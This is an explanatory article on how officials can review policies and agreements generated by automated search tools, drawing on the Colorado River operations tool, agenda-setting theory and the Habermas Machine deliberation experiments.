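# Human review of policies and agreements proposed by automated search

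## How automated search produces policies and agreements, and where people can review it

In government and diplomacy, automated search means using software to generate many draft rules, treaty terms or operating plans, score them against set criteria and keep the best. A generator, which may be a language model or an optimisation algorithm, produces the drafts, called candidates. A scorer rates them, for example by how likely each party is to accept the terms. The few candidates kept form a shortlist, which goes to the decision-maker, the person or body with authority to adopt the rule or sign the agreement.

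The process has six stages. Someone sets the goals and criteria, the generator produces candidates, the scorer rates them, a filter discards most of them, a display presents the rest, and the decision-maker chooses one or none. A reviewer is anyone who checks the search or its candidates before the decision-maker sees them. A review gate is a point at which a named person or body must approve, change or reject something before the process continues. An institution has to add these gates, since the software does not come with them.

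Several such tools are public or documented. SweetREX, a US government tool, proposes parts of federal regulations for deletion. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* compares ways of running two large reservoirs on the Colorado River. The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lets users assemble a draft settlement.

Automated search produces general rules or agreements, whereas automated decisions about individuals settle one person's loan, benefit or visa. A person formally makes the final decision on a rule or agreement, and the software has its influence earlier. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, by Helming and Marsh, makes much the same distinction. Its guidelines for officials and politicians leave aside automated welfare and immigration rulings and address how a chatbot's output can narrow the user's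 view of a problem. The usual remedy for individual decisions, a right to have a person look at the file, does little here because a person already signs every rule.

### Why anyone would use it

Speed is the most obvious attraction. Climate negotiations can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days and give each delegate over 100,000 pages to read, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. In Bonn in July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI tool that helped them order their priorities and find common ground. Coordination time fell by 60%, and 91% of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed. The founders of the company behind the tool wrote the article and cite feedback collected after the sessions, so the figures are better evidence that delegates liked the tool than that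 it improved their positions.

The argument that automated search can consider a wider range of options has firmer support. In older economic simulations, the modeller chose by hand which kinds of policy the program could try. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as "constrained by the imagination of the researcher". Neural networks can search a far larger space. Auctions are a good test because economists know the best design in some cases. They worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item more than forty years ago, but optimal designs for two or more items are still hard to find. RegretNet, a neural network that learns who should get each item and what they should pay, recovered the proven optimum where one exists and earned more revenue than earlier designs where none is known. So software can find good options that specialists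 missed. This is much harder to verify for a ceasefire or a river plan, which has no proven optimum to compare against.

Software can also find wording that people accept. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) describes an experiment with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground for a group. A modest majority of participants (56%) preferred its statements to human-written ones, but nobody had yet used the system in a conflict zone. Mathen and Sharma also ask whose definition of consensus such a system encodes.

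### Three kinds of generator

Where a policy comes down to numbers, such as a tax rate or the lake level at which water deliveries fall, the generator is usually an optimisation algorithm. One common type is the evolutionary algorithm, which samples sets of numbers at random, combines the best, eliminates the worst and repeats. In *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems*, Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020) applied an evolutionary algorithm to five reservoirs and four power plants in Colombia. Each candidate consisted of 12 numbers, and a model of the river, run on 14 years of daily inflows, scored it on average energy, firm (dependable) energy, flood hazard and disturbance to the natural flow. The search returned a set of non-dominated candidates, meaning those that no other candidate matches on every goal and beats on at least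 one. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023) reports about 250,000 simulated strategies for the agency's Colorado River tool, of which the agency loaded about 200 into the tool. Dam operators distrust policies that take the form of black-box functions, so Ritter and colleagues had the algorithm tune familiar rules such as target water levels. They concede that the resulting plans may perform worse than more flexible ones. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for review, because an engineer can dispute a target level but can do very little with the weights of a neural network.

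A language model writes candidate policies and agreements one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time, sampling from a set of probabilities, so the same instruction can yield a different draft on each run. Producing a hundred drafts takes little more effort than producing one. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, judge that drafting is perhaps what these models do best in policymaking. They also warn that fluent text makes errors hard to detect, and that whatever is absent from the training data is largely absent from the output. A large set of drafts may therefore vary much less than its size suggests. Helming and Marsh describe a related problem they call convergence, in which several people consult a chatbot, receive similar framings and mistake the similarity for independent agreement. SweetREX also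 uses a language model to produce text, and HUD (2026), the US housing department, tells staff in a reviewer guide that the model will use their typed explanations when drafting the proposed rule.

Tools that assemble agreements from a fixed list of clauses represent each candidate by which clauses it includes. The peace simulator uses 20 clauses, which its developers drew from peace plans published since January 2024 using AI-assisted content analysis, as CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains. People can easily review the individual clauses, because there are only 20 and each fits on a line or two. But no combination can contain a clause that isn't on the list, and a user trying out combinations may never think about what is missing.

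Some searches use a language model to propose numerical policies. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model proposes tax rates, simulated households react, and the model uses the results to propose new rates that balance productivity against equality. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses a language model to search over US marginal tax schedules in a simulated population. The language model's tendencies affect the numbers it proposes, so a reviewer needs to check for those effects as well as for problems in the numbers themselves.

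### Why people see only a selection

A list of 20 optional clauses allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible agreements, because each clause can be in or out. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 17,500 hours, or two years without a break. Some combinations make no sense. The simulator's list, for example, includes both NATO membership for Ukraine and a renunciation of it, and both tight sanctions on Russia and their easing. Removing every combination that contains either contradictory pair still leaves 589,824, which would take more than thirteen months to read without a break. Each additional clause doubles the total, which passes 10^15 at 50 clauses and 10^30 at 100. At that size, exhaustive search is out of reach for computers too, as Robu and Klein (2025) point out in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*.

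Reading the 20 clauses one at a time does not solve this, because the value of a clause can depend on which others are present. Robu and Klein write the value of an agreement to one party as

U = Σ αᵢxᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

where xᵢ is 1 if clause i is in and 0 if it is out, αᵢ is what the clause is worth alone, and αᵢⱼ is the gain or loss from having clauses i and j together. In their example a buyer values one item at 7 and another at 5, but the pair at only 7, since the second adds nothing once the buyer has the first. Peace terms can plausibly behave in the same way: a peacekeeping force and a defence pact might each reassure a country, and the two together might reassure it by less than the sum.

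Programs make the search manageable by skipping most combinations. Suppose 21 clauses form two clusters of ten, connected only through the remaining clause. The program can fix the linking clause at one setting, find the best version of each cluster separately, and then repeat with the other setting. This reduces the number of evaluations from 2,097,152 to 4,096, few enough for a person to read in about 68 hours. But this method depends on a correct map of which clauses affect each other. If somebody leaves a connection off the map, the program can miss the best bargain and still produce output that looks normal.

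People therefore review a selection of the proposals. It matters whether a person chose that selection for a reason or it resulted from a setting that nobody examined.

### What a person can check at each stage

Errors from the early stages are the hardest to find, because the shortlist contains no sign of them.

When an institution sets the goals, a reviewer can ask which interests count, how the software measures them and which limits it treats as fixed. The AI Economist, a tax-setting program that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, maximised total pre-tax income multiplied by a measure of equality, and gave a tax schedule no credit for anything else. If officials decide in advance how much weight to give electricity relative to flood safety, the search can return a single best compromise and never show them trade-offs they might have preferred. Water researchers call this policy myopia.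 Someone has to change the goals and run the search again to fix it, because studying the shortlist more closely won't reveal the missing options.

At the generation stage, reviewers can check how the permitted values, the list of clauses and the wording of the prompt limit the range of candidates. Helming and Marsh give the example of asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. It recommends congestion pricing. When asked how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. Both answers are defensible, but an official who asked only the first question would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot had taken "best" to mean "most efficient". Reviewers can't find a candidate the software never generated, even if they look through the rejected ones.

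Scoring needs the most technical scrutiny, especially when the scorer is a simulation of how people will behave. *GPS-Bench* (2026) warns that such a simulation can look plausible and still fail to reproduce the actors or outcomes of real policy. As that benchmark suggests, a reviewer can give the simulation only the information that was public before a past decision, then compare its predictions with what happened. A reviewer can also rerun the scorer under different rules, such as who speaks when, and see whether the ranking holds. In the experiment in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of a simulation altered the collective outcome even though the simulated participants kept the same preferences. A third check is to compare the simulation's answers with those of specialists. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* reports that when CSIS had the language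 model GPT-4o-mini play national leaders and answer survey questions about peace terms, its answers did not fully match those of human experts. That was a small model even in 2025, and a current one might come closer, but this would have to be tested. An institution can at least correct scoring errors if it has kept the losing candidates and can score them again.

Reviewers can also check the filtering step, provided the rejected drafts are kept. They can question the cut-off and read a sample of the drafts that fell below it. Once the rejects are deleted, the only option is a new run, and a language model may not write the same drafts again.

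The next step is to display the scores, often in a heatmap, which is a table or chart that turns them into colours or symbols so that some candidates look better at a glance. At this stage, the reviewer can compare the colours with the underlying numbers and ask who chose the boundary between green and yellow. Redrawing a chart is easier than undoing the first impression it made on a minister.

At the decision stage, a reviewer can check whether refusal was a practical option. That depends largely on the default, which is what happens to a candidate if the reviewer does nothing. The SweetREX instructions that FedScoop quotes make the proposed eliminations "the default case". Reviewers override the software when they depart from its recommendation, but they do so less often than they should because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After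 a policy or agreement is adopted, correcting it requires a new rulemaking or a new negotiation.

### Who does the reviewing

Technical staff can test the simulation, the permitted ranges and the code, so they are well suited to review the scorer. But their skills give them no special authority to decide how much flooding a town should accept in exchange for electricity.

Subject experts know how a policy works in practice. Ritter and colleagues needed Colombian water specialists to reconstruct how dam operators make decisions, because the companies don't share that information. Without such knowledge, a reviewer tends to accept an argument because it sounds convincing, so Helming and Marsh recommend sending the output to someone who knows the field.

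Lawyers check whether the decision-maker has the authority to adopt a candidate and whether its clauses contradict one another or existing law. Under the HUD guide, staff use a spreadsheet to agree or disagree with the model's finding on whether a statute requires a given section of a regulation, which is a legal question even if the staff member answering it is not a lawyer.

Affected parties can spot a missing interest that nobody inside the institution would notice, but they often arrive too late to do so. Mathen and Sharma find that civil society groups frequently join only after deployment, to limit the damage, and that communities living through a conflict often have no formal voice although they bear the greatest risk. The Colorado River process involved affected parties earlier. The Bureau of Reclamation held over 60 meetings with states, Tribes and others between March and October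 2024 to review and refine their proposals. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the environmental impact statement for the new operating rules, mentions insights from more than 500 strategies but says that public use of the Bureau's web tool did not count as formal input.

Independent bodies, such as an audit office, a court or an outside research group, have no stake in the candidate's success. This makes them the most credible reviewers, but it also means they usually review the candidate last, when they can examine only what others have kept.

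## Reviewing the goals and limits before the search runs

The first review should take place before the search starts, once someone has chosen the goals, the settings the software may adjust, the futures in which it will test each candidate, and the pass marks for success. These choices determine which candidates the search can find and which will look good. People can also discuss the choices more honestly at this stage, because nobody knows yet which plan a given pass mark favours. After the results arrive, a state that stands to lose water has a strong reason to prefer a different pass mark.

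For example, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large federal dams on the Colorado River, explained the settings of its web tool in online workshops during 2023, before it opened the tool that December.

### The model and its settings

Seven states, 30 Tribes and Mexico share the Colorado River. Its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, can together hold about 50 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is roughly 1,233 cubic metres). Several agreements that govern both lakes expire at the end of 2026. The new rules had to set how much water to release from Powell each year and how much to deliver from Mead to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada).

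The tool is a web page connected to the Colorado River Simulation System, the Bureau of Reclamation's long-term planning model. The model covers 15 major reservoirs and more than 500 water users, according to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (2023). A user supplies an operating rule, and the model combines it with river inflows, water demand and starting lake levels to calculate future lake levels, water use, river flow and power generation. Anyone could register and use the tool.

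Users built a rule by combining one of the Bureau's six ways to set Powell's releases with one of its eight ways to set Mead's deliveries, which gave 48 possible combinations. In a tiered rule, for example, users divided Powell's depth into up to five bands and assigned each band a yearly release. A continuous rule replaced the steps with a sloping line. Users could then add adjustments, such as a smaller release when the river's average flow over the past three or five years dropped below a chosen level. The Bureau picked the 48 combinations itself, using public comments and its own analysis. A seventh release option later raised the total to 56, according to *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (2025) by Smith and Bonham, two of the tool's builders.

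The tool left out other reservoirs, voluntary conservation and the division of shortages among users, which the Bureau planned to handle later as implementation details. That is sensible for a study of lake levels, since Lake Mead rises by the same amount whichever state takes the cut, but it omits much of what the states have to agree on in a negotiation. Before the search runs, a reviewer should therefore ask whether each omitted setting can wait until implementation.

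### How the seed strategies got there

The Bureau loaded the tool with about 200 "seed strategies", kept from a quarter of a million simulations, so that users would not start with an empty screen. An evolutionary algorithm called Borg, from Pennsylvania State University, found them by proposing values for the settings and using the river model's scores to propose better ones. Fixed constraints mark the limits of acceptable performance.

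The Bureau ran Borg on only ten of the 48 combinations. It chose them to cover many new ideas and to allow comparisons in which only one feature differed. Early results suggested that all ten reached similar ranges of performance and had the same main trade-offs, between stored water and deliveries and between Powell and Mead. These results make the choice look reasonable, although they cannot show what the other 38 would have produced.

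The modellers also chose Borg's goals from a longer list of measures. They looked for goals that would help the algorithm find diverse strategies, and Smith and Bonham report that the team tried several sets. Modellers can properly make that choice when the output is teaching material, and the Bureau told users that an algorithm had generated the seeds "for learning purposes only". If the output were going straight to a minister, the minister would need to approve the choice of goals.

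### The futures each strategy had to face

The Bureau says the basin faces deep uncertainty, meaning that specialists cannot agree on the right assumptions about future water supply and the basin has no agreed way to balance its competing priorities. Earlier plans mostly estimated risk as the percentage of simulated river flows that led to a bad result, which depends on which flows the modeller includes. The Bureau turned to many-objective robust decision making, which searches for strategies that balance several goals in different ways, tests each one in a wide range of futures without assigning probabilities to them, and then looks for the conditions under which each strategy fails.

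The tool tested every strategy in 8,400 futures, each 30 years long. The Bureau produced them by combining 400 sequences of river flow, seven levels of Upper Basin demand and three sets of starting lake levels. Some of the flow sequences come from the record from 1988 to 2020, some from climate models, and some from reshuffling a reconstructed 16th-century drought. To avoid gaps, the modellers sorted thousands of possible sequences into 90 groups by pattern and sampled across the groups.

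A strategy that succeeds in 60% of these futures does not have a 60% chance of success. The modellers picked the futures to cover the possibilities evenly, and a different selection would give a different percentage. The Bureau warned workshop participants that probability-based statistics do not suit this kind of data. A minister who sees "60%" will probably read it as a probability, so whoever approves the futures should also approve the sentence that explains the percentage.

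A demonstration by the Bureau shows how much the results depend on the assumed demand and starting lake levels. The Bureau counted an outcome as unacceptable if Powell fell below 3,525 feet, or Mead below 1,050 feet, in more than 20% of months over the first 20 years. With low starting levels and Upper Basin demand of 4 million acre-feet a year, 278 of the 400 flow sequences (69.5%) had unacceptable outcomes. Raising demand to 6 million increased the number to 341. Keeping demand at 4 million but starting from the middle lake levels reduced it to 137 (34.25%).

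Those middle levels soon proved too optimistic. The Bureau took all three starting points from projections made in June 2023 for the end of 2026, and the middle one put Powell at 3,583 feet and Mead at 1,071. Smith and Bonham report that the lakes stood at 3,566 and 1,067 feet by February 2025. In August 2026 both reached record lows, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Two-thirds of the tool's futures therefore began with more water than the lakes held when the government made its decision. The starting level matters mainly in the first ten years or so, and the Bureau documented separate starting conditions for its final environmental analysis. Even so, when reviewers approve assumptions, they need to set a date after which someone must check them again.

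Reviewers should also ask where the data came from. All seven demand levels come from a schedule adopted in 2022 by the Upper Colorado River Commission, which represents the upstream states. Those states have an interest in how much water planners expect them to use. The Bureau relied less on their forecast by adding five constant levels, from 4 to 6 million acre-feet, and by stating that the variations represented nobody's position.

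### Pass marks, robustness and vulnerability

Robustness is the share of tested futures in which a strategy performs acceptably:

R = (futures with an acceptable outcome) / (all futures tested)

The definition of "acceptable" has five parts: a measure, a preferred direction, a threshold, a frequency and a period. In one example from the Bureau, "acceptable" means that Lake Mead stays above 1,000 feet more than 85% of the time over ten years. Users of the tool could set all five parts.

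Changing one part of the definition of robustness, such as the pass mark, can greatly change the result, just as changing the colour cut-offs can change how a heatmap looks. In another of the Bureau's examples, an outcome counts as desirable if Lake Mead stays above 1,050 feet in more than 80% of the next 30 years. The strategy passes in 90 of 400 flow sequences, or 22.5%. If the requirement falls from 80% of years to 50%, the same strategy passes in 175 sequences, or 43.75%. Its robustness score almost doubles, even though the simulated water levels are the same.

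Judging policies by averages alone is risky. The Bureau showed two policies that each kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet in 96% of years, averaged over three flow sequences. One policy met the stricter 1,050-foot standard in none of the three sequences, and the other met it in one.

Robustness counts failures without measuring their severity, so missing the threshold by an inch counts the same as emptying the lake. Vulnerability analysis helps by identifying the conditions that lead to failure. A statistical model sorts the futures by features such as average flow and demand, and might show that a plan fails whenever flow is below some level *a*, and also at higher flows if demand exceeds some level *b*. Unlike a percentage alone, this result shows the agency what to monitor after adoption and lets a water manager judge from experience whether those conditions are likely.

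### Four plans and three winners

Suppose a search has two goals, one for storage in the lakes and one for deliveries to users, and returns four plans. The table gives the share of futures in which each plan meets each goal.

| Plan | Storage goal | Delivery goal | Average | Lower of the two | Both goals in the same future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 30–50% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 30–65% |
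| C | 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 30–50% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20–60% |

B dominates D because it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one (here, five points better on both). None of A, B and C dominates another, so somebody has to choose a rule for ranking them. Averaging the two shares produces a three-way tie. Judging each plan by the goal it meets least well favors B. An agency that puts storage first would choose A, and one that puts deliveries first would choose C. Facts about the river can't settle which rule to use, so the choice is a policy decision, even if it takes only one line of code.

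Weighting the goals puts plan B, the balanced plan, at a disadvantage here, even though it sounds like a neutral compromise. If storage gets weight *w* and deliveries get 1 − *w*, plan A scores 50 + 30*w*, plan C scores 80 − 30*w*, and plan B scores 65 whatever the weight. A wins when *w* is above one half, C wins when it is below, and all three tie at one half. An official who approves a weighted score before the weights are set has therefore ruled out a clear win for the balanced plan, probably without knowing it.

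As the last column shows, the separate shares do not determine how often a plan meets both goals in the same future. Depending on how far the good futures overlap, B could meet both in 30% to 65% of futures, and D in 20% to 60%. D could therefore meet both goals in 60% of futures while B does so in only 30%. If people care most about having both at once, D may be the better plan even though it looked dominated. One plan dominates another only on the goals listed, which is another reason to review the list before the search runs.

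### What to approve, and who should approve it

| Item | What to ask | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Which affected interests have no measure? | The decision-maker, after hearing the affected parties |
| Adjustable settings | Which options can the search never produce? Is the main dispute among them? | The decision-maker, with advice from subject experts |
| Fixed limits | Does law or physics require this limit, or did someone choose it for convenience? | Lawyers for legal limits, engineers for physical ones |
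| Assumed futures | Who supplied the data, how old are they, and what would a worse case look like? | Technical staff, plus a specialist from outside the institution |
| Pass marks | How far do the results move if the mark moves? | The decision-maker, after hearing the affected parties |
| Summary rule | Which plan would win under a different rule? | The decision-maker |

The decision-maker appears in four of the six rows because those rows contain value judgements. Modellers tend to make these judgements by default, because the software won't run until someone fills in the field. Modellers should instead draft the options and show how each would affect a few test plans, and the decision-maker should sign off on the choice. The same six rows also suit a tool that checks text, such as SweetREX, which has nine criteria for regulations.

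Fixed limits are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in the results. The Colorado tool holds demand downstream of Lake Mead at 9 million acre-feet a year unless a strategy changes it, and 1.5 million of that goes to Mexico under a treaty. In its environmental analysis, the Bureau of Reclamation applied the same assumptions about reduced deliveries to Mexico to every alternative. It stated that these assumptions did not interpret the treaty and tested others in an appendix, so a lawyer can review them.

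### From 500 strategies to one decision

Users and the Bureau had entered about 500 strategies in the tool before it closed in March 2026, but these had no formal standing. States, Tribes, conservation groups and others submitted their proposals separately, and the Bureau's staff modelled the detailed ones and helped their sponsors refine them. In November 2024 the government announced five options, with working titles such as "Cooperative conservation" and "Basin hybrid" (Deseret News, 2024). The Alternatives Report followed on 17 January 2025, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Biden-Harris Administration Leaves Colorado River Basin On Path to Success* (2025) presented it as data to support an agreement among the states.

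The agreement did not come. In January 2026 the Bureau published a draft environmental impact statement with five alternatives and no preferred one. The Bureau gives a human or institutional origin for each:

- No Action returns to the kind of operations that preceded the 2007 guidelines, and environmental law requires the Bureau to include it.
- Basic Coordination contains what the government could do without new agreements among water users.
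- Enhanced Coordination builds on ideas from Tribes, federal agencies and others.
- Maximum Operational Flexibility draws on a proposal from conservation organisations.
- Supply Driven came out of talks among the seven states in 2025, after the Alternatives Report.

No public document traces any of the five alternatives to a seed strategy, and the design of the search makes a direct route unlikely. Every alternative has four elements, and the tool did not model two of them, storage of conserved water and measures upstream of Lake Powell, in any detail, so a seed could have supplied at most half of an alternative. The Supply Driven plan sets Powell's release at 65% of the river's average natural flow over three years. All ten combinations that Borg searched start from the lake's level and use recent flow only as an adjustment, if at all. The search therefore did not include the supply-driven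 approach that all seven states were actively considering in 2025, and Borg could only have approximated it.

Indirect influence is quite possible. Maximum Operational Flexibility bases shortages on the combined storage of seven reservoirs and on recent flows, and the tool offered both options. The Water Desk's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates helped write parts of that plan. Smith and Bonham add that non-governmental organisations, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to prepare their input to the environmental review. Any of them might have borrowed from a seed. The Bureau acknowledges insights from the tool but does not say which strategies they came from.

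Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the tool concealed whether each strategy was built by hand, custom-modelled or loaded in advance, as the Bureau had promised users it would.

That secrecy let a state explore a concession without revealing it to the others, and the seeds gave what Smith and Bonham call "cover" for the anonymous runs. Labelling the seeds would have removed that cover, because every unlabelled strategy would then obviously have come from a person. An agency in the same position could record each strategy's origin under seal and publish, after the decision, how many machine-found strategies had contributed to the proposals.

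The final environmental impact statement of July 2026 added a sixth option, which the Bureau preferred. It sets limits for ten years, within which the government will write new operating rules every two years. For example, Powell's annual releases must normally stay between 5 and 12 million acre-feet, and Lower Basin shortages can reach 3 million acre-feet. The Bureau modelled a representative version of this option and compared it with the others on five measures. In the driest futures, that version kept Powell above 3,500 feet in 62% of months, against 87% for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 72% for Enhanced Coordination. In a drought like the worst decade on record, it protected the lakes about as well as those two and imposed smaller shortages. The Bureau concluded that the option "appropriately balances" the trade-offs. That judgement is defensible, much like choosing plan B, but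 the Bureau's summary of the trade-offs includes no rule that would let a reader derive it.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028 on 21 August 2026. The rules cut Lower Basin use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, which reduces Arizona's share by 27.1%, Nevada's by 16.7% and California's by 10%, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). The web tool could not have compared ways of dividing that cut. Nevada and two of its water agencies sued on 24 August, alleging, among other things, that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

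### Can people state their goals before they see any options?

Many people discover what they want by looking at what is available. A town may say that it cares only about water supply until it sees a plan that ruins its fishing. If so, people who must give final goals before the search will give answers they later disown. The Colorado talks give this objection some support, because experienced officials who had spent years with the parties misjudged what they would accept. Colorado Politics' *With no 7-state deal* (2026) reports acting commissioner Scott Cameron's statement that the Interior Department had three times offered solutions it thought the seven states could accept, and had been wrong each time. He had also found it "almost inconceivable" that a seven-state deal would fall outside the draft's five alternatives.

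The objection is strongest against weights, but many-objective search largely avoids it there. The algorithm needs a list of goals but no ranking of them, so people can decide how much storage to trade for deliveries after they see the possible trade-offs. If the institution keeps the full simulation results, it can also change its pass marks later and recalculate robustness without a new search. The exception is a pass mark that the algorithm uses as a constraint, because it steers the search away from candidates that miss it. Adding a missing goal or setting also requires a new search.

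Goals can therefore change in rounds. The institution approves a first version, runs a small search, shows people the results and lets them revise the goals. Each revision needs a record of the old and new values, who requested the change, who approved it, the reason, the candidates people had seen by then, and the ranking under both versions. Without this record, an outsider cannot tell whether a group learned something or lowered the requirement from 80% of years to 50% to keep a favourite candidate in contention. The Colorado tool's builders revised their search goals, but their published slides list neither the successive versions nor the reasons.

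The Bureau handled a gap in its final analysis better. Its framework calls for adjusting releases mid-year, but officials were still discussing how to do so when the modellers had to settle their assumptions, so the analysis left these adjustments out. The Bureau disclosed this and explained why it expected annual releases to stay within the same range.

Rounds take time, and a party that likes the current rules can use extra rounds to delay changing them. According to Colorado Politics, Colorado's Becky Mitchell told a conference that writing new river rules every two years would mean almost constant renegotiation, which she called "incredibly difficult". An institution should therefore set the number of rounds and the closing date at the first gate, before anyone knows who would gain from another round.

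## Cutting many candidates to a shortlist: who decides what is dropped

After the search, most of the candidates must be dropped. The Colorado River modellers, for example, kept only about one simulated strategy in 1,250. Decision-makers can choose only from the candidates that remain, which gives power to whoever sets the filter. Scholars studied this kind of power decades before anyone automated it, and the simplest model of it uses only three numbers.

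### Power over the list

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums on local spending. A body such as a school board proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposing body the agenda setter.

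Suppose the status quo is 20, the decision-maker's ideal is 50 and the proposer's ideal is 90, and the decision-maker dislikes overshooting as much as falling short. The status quo is 30 points from the decision-maker's ideal, so the decision-maker will accept anything up to 80, which is equally far on the other side. The proposer offers 80 and gets it. Although free to refuse, the decision-maker ends up no better off than under the status quo. If the list also contains an option at 50, the decision-maker takes that instead.

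With a status quo *q*, a decision-maker's ideal *m* and a proposer's ideal *s*, where *q* < *m* < *s*, the result of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is

outcome = min(s, 2m − q)

A worse status quo therefore helps the proposer. If the status quo is 40, the proposer can get only 60, but if it is 10, the proposer can get the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. In peace talks, the alternative to signing is often more fighting, which gives whoever draws up the shortlist wide latitude to choose the terms they prefer.

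A longer list does not necessarily help. If the decision-maker's ideal is 50 and the list offers 70, 80 and 90, they will choose 70, which is 20 points too high, and may well remember having had three options. An option close to the ideal would protect them, but nobody can tell from the list alone whether the filter removed one.

The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept. Human drafters usually have to guess, but a scorer that predicts acceptance can estimate the limit. A search that maximises one side's interests, subject to the other side's agreement, will therefore tend to return something like the 80. The model also assumes that nobody else can propose an option. That assumption holds less well when software does the search, because a decision-maker who distrusts the shortlist can order another search if the office running the software agrees to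 run it.

None of this requires bad motives. Romer and Rosenthal's typical agenda setter is a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the service deserves more money. They also see one advantage in controlled agendas, which always produce a decision, whereas open majority voting can cycle through the options without settling on one.

Their paper is theoretical. It proposed a test on Oregon school districts, whose fall-back budgets depended on a figure from 1916, but reported no result. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew partly out of a real committee decision, and concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to determine what a group decides. It could not establish how wide the range of such cases is.

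Voting several times does not solve the problem if the same office makes every proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that an agenda setter can have dictatorial power over a voting body under two conditions. The setter must be able to adapt each new proposal to the current default, and there must be room for a change that the setter prefers and the voters will pass. The paper describes the second condition as widely satisfied. It also shows that setters gain from linking unrelated issues, which is easy when a candidate is a bundle of 20 clauses.

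### A filter made of predictions

In the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground, the filter is itself a model of the people it serves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. A typical group had five members, and one question took about 15 minutes:

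1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, much smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. One statement wins and 15 drop out.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
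6. Each member writes a critique of the favourite. The machine drafts and filters again with the critiques in hand, the members rank the new statements, and finally they choose between the first favourite and the revised one.

If a group ranks four statements in step 5, it chooses among the winners of four simulated elections. The machine has already discarded the other 60 of the 64 drafts.

The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and training adjusts the scores so that the chance of that person preferring statement *i* to statement *j* is

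P(i over j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

A draft that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred to it. A draft can therefore lose because the members would dislike it or because the reward model misread somebody's paragraph, and the members cannot tell which.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, keeps near-identical options from splitting the vote, a common problem when software writes the options. Suppose three of five people want a compromise and two want no change, and the generator produces three near-identical versions of the compromise. If each supporter has a different favourite version, a count of first choices gives each version one vote and "no change" wins with two. The Schulze method compares options in pairs instead, so every version of the compromise beats "no change" by three to two. When the pairwise results form a circle, it compares chains of victories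 and rates each chain by its weakest victory.

### What the trials found

The first section of the published results compares the machine with amateur human mediators. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to write the group's statement. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The 56% preference for the machine comes from members comparing one of its statements with one from the mediator, without a round of critiques.

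That is a modest win over motivated beginners, and the machine's entry had already beaten 15 rival drafts. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although their lead in endorsement remained after correcting for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, the qualities that matter most in a filter. The experiment does not show that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat.

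The results of the critique round are more encouraging. In groups that began divided, the minority averaged 29% of members. In an analysis of the wording, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional to the minority's size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases. To check that members weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers gave another 245 people some revised statements that used their critiques and some that ignored them. People ranked the ones that used their critiques higher. Members can therefore change the text by objecting after the filter, but they can't object to the removal of drafts they never saw.

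The share of groups in which everyone took the same side also rose, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first main set. Agreement did not increase among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, without expert witnesses, and opinion shifted in a common direction on five. For example, support for making asylum entry easier rose from 39% to 51%.

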